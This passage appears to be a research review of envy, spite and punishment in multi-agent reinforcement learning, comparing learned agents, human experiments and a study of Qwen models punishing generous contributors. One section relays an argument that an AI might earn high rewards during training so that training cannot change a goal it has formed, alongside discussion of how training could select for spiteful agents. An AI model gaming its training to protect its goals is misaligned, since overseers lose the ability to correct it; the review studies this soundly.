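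Sharing agents are badly placed to defend themselves if an outsider does get in. An agent that values the outsider's reward like everyone else's loses reward by punishing the outsider. In a group of five with an s of 0.6, a fine is worthwhile only if it saves the shooter more than nine apples or brings the group a much larger benefit. This weakness comes from the same positive weight on others' rewards that protects against spite. Wei and colleagues list it among the limits of their method, whose agents tend not to punish free riders.

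Leaving outsiders out of the mixture solves this problem, but it can strengthen the incentive to harm them. Suppose four agents share equally among themselves and place no value on a fifth. One of them puts the outsider in time-out, giving up 0.6 apples to aim. Of the five apples the outsider misses, the shooter eats two and its partners eat three. A selfish shooter would gain 1.4 apples. The sharing agent counts its partners' apples as much as its own, so it values the shot at 4.4 apples, more than three times as much, even though the outsider may have done nothing wrong. If the mixture had included all five agents, the shot would have been a loss, because the outsider's five missed apples would have cancelled the five that the others ate.

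This prediction comes from the formula, and there is little evidence on it yet. In Gao and Ventresca's experiments, where agents in a triangle cared only about each other, the agents outside it generally fired more than most of those inside. But agents in these experiments could only fine one another. A fair test would give a sharing group a time-out beam and compare how often its members hit outsiders with how often they hit each other.

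## When learned punishment amounts to spite

In Harvest, envious agents made the apples last by fining neighbors that ate too fast. In Take apples, envious agents destroyed a luckier neighbor's food although there was nobody to police. These results suggest an argument that envy installs spite, with three premises, each less well supported than the one before. First, the reward formula rewards an agent when a richer agent loses points. Second, training turns this incentive into a readiness to harm others even when the harm can't change their behavior. Third, this readiness persists when the agent meets new partners or after the designer removes the envy term.

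### Being paid for a rival's loss

The formula is almost enough to settle the first premise. In a pair, an agent with an α of 5 that is behind its rival values each point the rival gains at −0.83 of a point of its own. The fining beam becomes worthwhile at −0.02, so the agent's aversion is about forty times what is needed.

One objection is that the agent is trying to close the gap, not to make the rival suffer. Collecting more apples would also reduce its envy, and once it has caught up, it gains nothing from harming the rival further. But an agent often has no quick way to earn more, as in Take apples, and can then close the gap only by harming the rival. The definition by Macé and colleagues still counts ill will as spite when it appears only under some conditions, such as being behind. The premise therefore holds, but only for spite toward agents that are ahead.

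### From a payment to a habit of harming

A reward formula describes what training reinforces, which isn't always what an agent learns. In Harvest, agents with a very small α kept harvesting, and the inequity-averse pairs that Wei and colleagues trained stopped the random firing seen early in training. Even agents that learn to fine others may do so because a fined rival leaves the patch.

Take apples rules out that kind of motive, but agents gave up almost nothing by pressing the button, so the game doesn't show that they would sacrifice reward to harm others. In the beam fights in Harvest, agents gave up hundreds of points to fine one another, but some of those shots may have driven attackers away. The evidence that envious agents value another agent's loss therefore comes from a different game than the evidence that they will sacrifice reward to cause one.

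### Whether the habit lasts

Once training stops, the agent follows its learned policy, so deleting the envy term from the reward formula does not change its behavior. If the agent has learned to fire at neighbors with higher smoothed rewards, and can still observe those rewards, it will probably fire at unfamiliar agents too.

If training continues without the term, the habit should fade, because each hit now loses the agent a point and relieves no penalty. Selfish agents learned to stop their early firing for the same reason. The habit could fade slowly if the agent rarely has an occasion to fire. Macé and colleagues give a related example from game theory, in which players cooperate because any defection would bring permanent retaliation. If nobody defects during training, nobody carries out the threat, so training never corrects its harshness.

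Macé and colleagues also expect spite to last for the more general reason that agents tend to protect their own preferences. They describe an AI whose early motives harden into a goal. By then the AI understands how training works, so it earns high rewards to keep training from changing that goal. To prevent spite in such a system, developers would have to predict which motives training produces early on and what goal those motives turn into. Macé and colleagues are unsure that either prediction is possible. If the final result depends mainly on the training objective instead, a less spiteful objective could still help. Nothing suggests that the small networks playing Harvest understand their training, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

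The main results on envious agents in Harvest come from groups that kept the envy term until the end of training, so they can't show whether envy leaves a lasting tendency to fine others. A direct experiment would train agents with a high α and then copy them. One set of copies would stop learning and play with selfish strangers. The other would keep training with α set to zero. If the second set gave up fining as quickly as selfish beginners do, envy would have left only a habit that is easily unlearned.

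The closest evidence comes from people. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, 200 participants responded to offers in the ultimatum game, first for themselves and then on behalf of a "teacher," who told them after each choice what the teacher would have preferred. They then played for themselves again, with a new proposer each time and no feedback. Some teachers rejected every unequal offer, while others rejected only those that left the teacher with less. Participants whose teacher rejected every unequal offer became more likely to reject offers that favored themselves. Their rejection rate rose about 10 percentage points more than the other group's for offers of 70 cents out of a dollar, and about 15 points more for offers of 90 cents.

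A model in which participants inferred the teacher's envy and guilt fitted their choices during the teaching phase better than one in which they learned a separate response to each offer. This suggests that people can learn a preference and apply it to new partners. The journal's editors rated the evidence as incomplete, partly because participants' guilt may have faded over time, depending on how selfish their teacher was. The participants also learned from someone's stated wishes, unlike envious agents, which learn from their own rewards.

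### Four tests

To find out why an agent punishes, researchers can change the circumstances and see when it stops. The table shows what to expect under each of four motives when two agents interact.

| Change | Deterrence | Envy | Vengefulness | General spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target can't learn that anyone punished it | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| The target has cooperated | Stops | Continues if the target is ahead | Stops | Continues |
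| Punishing costs as much as it takes away | Continues if the future benefit is large | Stops | Continues if the desire is strong | Continues only if the weight is below −1 |
| The target is no longer ahead | Continues if the target still defects | Stops | Continues | Continues |

The price at which an agent stops punishing is better evidence of its motive than a decline in punishment as the price rises, because a rising price discourages every kind of punishment. In a one-shot game, an agent with an α of 0.5 would pay up to 16.7 points to take 50 from a rival far ahead of it, and no envious agent would pay the full 50.

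The tests are harder to run on trained agents than on people. If a researcher raises the charge for a hit from 1 point to 40 after training, an agent that can't observe the charge will fire as before, which shows only that it doesn't know the charge has changed. The agent needs to experience different charges during training and be able to see which one applies. It also needs to encounter final rounds and targets that can't react during training, and be able to recognize them.

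### Revenge and equality in people

Tests with human players are easier to interpret because experimenters can explain the rules to them. Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge*, recruited 4,912 people for a two-player game played once and anonymously. One player could steal 20 cents from the other, who could then pay to punish. The starting amounts varied, so a theft left some victims behind the thief and others level or ahead. Each 5 cents a victim spent on punishment took 15 cents from the thief in some games but only 5 in others, where punishing could never close a gap.

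| | Share who punished when 5 cents took 15 | Share who punished when 5 cents took 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner did not steal | 4% | 3% |
| Partner stole, victim not behind | 19% | 6% |
| Partner stole, victim behind | 34% | 10% |

Some people punished thieves who were no richer than they were, and some paid for punishment that left the gap between them unchanged. Envy can't explain either choice, and Bone and Raihani attribute both to revenge. But people also cared about equality. When punishment could close the gap, they punished more often if the theft had put them behind, and the amount they chose most often made the payoffs equal. When victims who were not behind did punish, they usually chose the harshest punishment available. *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2012) had earlier reported that theft led to punishment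 only when it left the victim worse off than the thief.

*Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* questions whether punishment in one-shot games is proof of revenge. Researchers have often taken it as proof, since there is no later round to influence, but the punishment could still aim to deter because a punished player may behave better toward someone else outside the laboratory.

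Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr dealt with this possibility by hiding the punishment in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014). In their game, players could entrust money to a trustee, who received a multiple of it and could return half, a quarter or nothing. A punisher could then pay to reduce the trustee's earnings, losing 1 unit for every 2 taken away. In the hidden condition, the trustee was never told about the punishment and couldn't infer it from the final payment. The 111 punishers had to pass a quiz on this.

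They still paid more to punish trustees who had returned nothing than to punish those who had returned a fair share. They also punished more when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when a computer had made that choice, so envy and general spite cannot fully explain the punishment. Punishment was more common and more severe when the trustee would learn of it, so deterrence also mattered.

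The punishers' stated motives were a poor measure of how much they punished for revenge. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence at 3.06 on average and retribution at 1.75, and their retribution ratings didn't correlate with how much they spent on hidden punishment.

Bone and Raihani suggest that people may desire revenge because it deterred cheats in the repeated encounters in which human psychology evolved. The desire then persists in a game where deterrence is impossible. Similarly, if punishment increases a learning agent's reward during training by keeping rivals away, the agent may later punish rivals that can't respond. It would fail the deterrence test even though it was never rewarded for another's loss.

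Revenge also differs from a general wish to harm. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) repeatedly let people harm anonymous others at no cost to themselves, in a way the victims could not recognize as spite. Most people either did no harm or did as much as they could, and most were consistent over time. Because harming others was free, the experiment could detect spite too mild for people to pay for, which tests that require people to give up money would miss.

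### Punishing those who contribute most

*Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) defines antisocial punishment as punishing the players who contribute the most to the group. Envy is an unlikely motive in the standard game with a common pot. Everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so the player who put in the most ends the round with the least. An envious player would punish the free riders, who end with more.

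Antisocial punishment does more damage in some games than in others. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in Southern Europe, where such punishment is common. In the standard game it reduced cooperation, as earlier studies had found. In a second version, where the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, the option to punish raised contributions substantially and people used it less. One possible reason is that low contributors in this version also limit their own earnings, so they have more reason to respond to a fine.

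The experiment in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied how many players cooperated and found more antisocial punishment when cooperation was common. Comparisons between societies usually find less of it where cooperation is common, but these are correlations, and antisocial punishment may be what keeps cooperation low in the societies where it is widespread.

Some language models have also punished high contributors. In June 2026, Teo added a punishment stage to the token game described earlier. After seeing what the others had contributed, a model could pay 1 token to take 3 from any of them. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight family, in six sizes. Teo measured how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it had contributed, so a positive number means the models punished generous players more.

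| Model size (billions of parameters) | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 7 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| 32 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

The 1.5B and 14B models strongly targeted high contributors in the first round, before anyone had punished them, so they can't have been retaliating. In later rounds, how much punishment a model received had almost no relation to how much it gave out next. Deterrence doesn't explain the punishment either, since punishing contributors discourages contributions. The option to punish lowered final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens in these models, whereas it raises them by about 12 tokens in people.

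This pattern would look spiteful in a person, but the models may not have understood what they were doing. The prompt listed each member's contribution and asked for a number from 0 to 10 for each member. A small model might have just assigned larger numbers to larger contributions. The results also changed with the wording of the prompt and showed no clear trend with model size. The largest model punished low contributors more. Teo presents the finding as a secondary observation that others need to replicate.

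### Punishment that doesn't start from envy

An agent can learn to punish without comparing its earnings with those of other agents. The norm-learning agents of Vinitsky and colleagues, described earlier, receive a bonus for punishing behavior that they expect the group to punish, and usually a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else. The first punishment freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards removes it for 25 steps and takes 10 points from it.

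In one of their games, agents plant berries of three colors, and each color grows faster the more common it is. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colors, and half get twice as much from green. Groups with the norm-learning system were more likely to settle on one color and earned more. Agents hit each other with the beam about as often as before, so the improvement came from how they used it. In a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, hits increased. But some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers, and punished agents that planted anything else.

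These agents would fail the deterrence test, because they receive the bonus whether or not the target learns anything. They still differ from spiteful agents, because the bonus rewards the act of punishing, and they would receive it even if the beam did the target no harm.

Rewarding agents for punishing others can still go wrong. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested a similar norm-based method in Coins. Both agents came to punish every action and never learned to collect coins, because they could maximize their reward with the bonuses for punishing alone.

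A group can also enforce rules that protect nobody. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* describes a berry-eating game in which some berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect so late that agents had trouble learning to avoid them. Punishment for eating these berries gave the agents an immediate reason to stop. When a harmless berry was also made taboo, so that agents were punished for eating something that hurt no one, they learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and to obey, and they did better in the middle of training. The later version of this work, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), explains that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow rules in general by giving them practice.

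In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) made punishers lose far more. Groups of five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, and punishing someone took 10 points from the punisher and only 3 from the target. An envious agent would never do this, since it would fall further behind. A spiteful agent would do it only if it were willing to lose more than 3.3 points for each point it took from the target.

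The agents learned to punish only when punishing a defector gained them points overall. With a bonus of 7 points, the punisher still lost 3 points overall. The agents didn't learn to punish, and cooperation failed, even though justified punishment improved an agent's reputation and agents could choose partners by reputation. With a bonus of 12, the punisher gained 2 points overall and cooperation emerged. Early in training, agents that could punish only their own partners often punished cooperators. They later learned to punish only defectors, and punished less as defectors became rare. When agents could punish players in other pairs, cooperation was more common, but they continued to punish some cooperators.

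The agents punished defectors because they were rewarded for doing so. This reward gave them a reason to punish any defector, whether or not the defector would change its behavior, but no reason to punish a cooperator. Without that reward, they would have no reason to punish at all.

Tang and colleagues designed agents that don't have to learn when to punish. Each agent trains a network to recognize which actions by others would most reduce its own reward. It then follows a fixed rule, punishing those actions more severely the more harmful they seem. In the main experiments, the punisher loses as much reward as the target, so envy would give it no reason to punish. Under this rule, the agent punishes less often if punishment repeatedly fails to reduce a partner's defections.

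Small fines are enough to deter defection in a group where everyone uses this rule. In a five-player game, each player who contributes 1 point gets 0.6 back, a net loss of 0.4. If each of the four others fines a defector 0.1, the fines cancel the 0.4 the defector saved by not contributing. When the researchers varied the fine and the punisher's loss separately in this game, groups cooperated fully once the fine reached 0.3, at every punisher's loss tested up to 1.4 points.

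The researchers also tested a trained agent against partners that followed fixed rules. It punished a constant defector often at first and then eased off, and it spared a constant cooperator. An agent that punishes to deter should behave this way, but the designers had written the easing off into this agent's rule. In groups that trained together, easing off made almost no difference to returns in Coins (24.63 with it and 24.62 without), because partners soon learned to avoid punishment.

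The method's weak point is that it defines defection by harm to the punisher. In Harvest, any apple a neighbor eats is one the punisher can't have, so an agent could come to treat even careful harvesting as defection. Tang and colleagues did not test the method in Harvest.

| Approach | Whom agents punish | What the punisher pays | What the target loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy with the fining beam | Agents that are far enough ahead | 1 point | 50 points |
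| Learned norms | Agents doing what the group tends to punish | Time, plus a penalty for going against the norm | 25 steps, then 25 more steps and 10 points for a second hit |
| Pointless rules | Agents that eat a forbidden berry, poisonous or not | Some reward if the target broke no rule | Some reward |
| Direct punishment | Mostly defectors, after early mistakes | 10 points, minus a bonus of 12 if the target defected | 3 points |
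| Adaptive punishment | Agents whose actions reduce the punisher's reward | The same as the target loses, in the main experiments | Up to 0.4 to 2.1 points, depending on the game |

### How training could select for spite

Macé and colleagues wrote their analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent destructive conflict involving AI systems. A spiteful agent is more likely to choose a fight over a settlement. Suppose two agents would each lose 10 points in a fight. If one of them values the other's points at −0.5, the other's loss is worth 5 points to it, so the fight counts as a net loss of only 5 points.

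One account describes four ways in which training might produce spiteful agents. First, spite can work as a commitment. If others believe that an agent will accept heavy losses to hurt them, they may give in to its demands. Games like Chicken reward this, because backing down is the best response to an opponent that won't. The proposed remedy is to leave such games out of training.

Spite can also directly help an agent when its score is compared with a rival's. Suppose developers keep only the better of two agents, and one has 10 points while its rival has 12. If the first agent uses the fining beam, it drops to 9 and the rival drops to −38, so the first agent is kept. If the developers judged each agent by its own score, using the beam would be a mistake. Macé and colleagues therefore recommend judging absolute performance and replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same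 skills. An envy term in a reward formula creates much the same pressure, but in that case the designer adds the comparison deliberately.

A system trained on human behavior or judgments may also learn spite, because people often retaliate when it doesn't benefit them. To reduce this risk, developers could filter the training data or tell the people who provide demonstrations how to act in conflicts.

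The last possibility is that an agent that learned to punish as a useful deterrent generalizes badly and punishes far too harshly in an unfamiliar situation. Developers could search for situations that provoke such behavior and penalize it in training. They could also reward agents for benefiting others, as reward sharing does.

Developers may still want agents to punish uncooperative behavior, so all these remedies require reliable ways to distinguish such punishment from spite. Rivals might also offer worse deals to an AI they thought less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know about the change or may already have committed themselves. They consider reducing spite only moderately more likely to help than to hurt.

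### Costly harm without a social term

Costly harm can spread even when no agent's reward depends on how others do. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, simulated 50 agents that repeatedly chose partners. When two "social" agents meet, each gets 1 point. A "spiteful" agent gives up c points to make its partner lose b points, where b and c add up to 1. If b is 0.8, a spiteful agent that meets a social one ends up with 0.8 and leaves its partner with 0.2, while two spiteful agents get nothing.

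Harming can persist even though it always lowers an agent's own payoff. Both spiteful and social agents learn by reinforcement to visit social agents. Spiteful agents therefore have few visitors and meet mostly social partners, while social agents meet both kinds. Occasionally, an agent observes another and copies its behavior if the other earned more per meeting.

A simplified version of the model shows how a single spiteful agent can spread its behavior. The spiteful agent visits one social agent and nobody visits it, so it averages 0.8. The agent it visits typically has two other meetings, both with social partners, and averages (1 + 1 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.73. That agent sees the spiteful agent doing better and copies it. On average, this happens whenever b is above 0.75, meaning the victim loses more than three times what the harming agent loses. In the full simulations, every population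 ended up with a single behavior. When the harming agent lost little enough relative to the damage it did, that behavior was often spite, which left everyone with almost nothing.

Fulker and colleagues use "spite" to mean that an agent gives up points to harm a partner, though their agents don't value the partner's loss. The harm spreads because agents copy whoever earns more per meeting, which compares agents' earnings even though their rewards don't. When agents instead copied those with the highest total earnings, spite quickly died out because social agents had more meetings. A selfish agent that learned from its own rewards whether to harm would also tend to stop, because harming always loses it points. The danger is greater if developers train a population and repeatedly replace weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. A score averaged over meetings could then favor an agent that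 reduced its partners' points, even if every agent's reward counts only its own.
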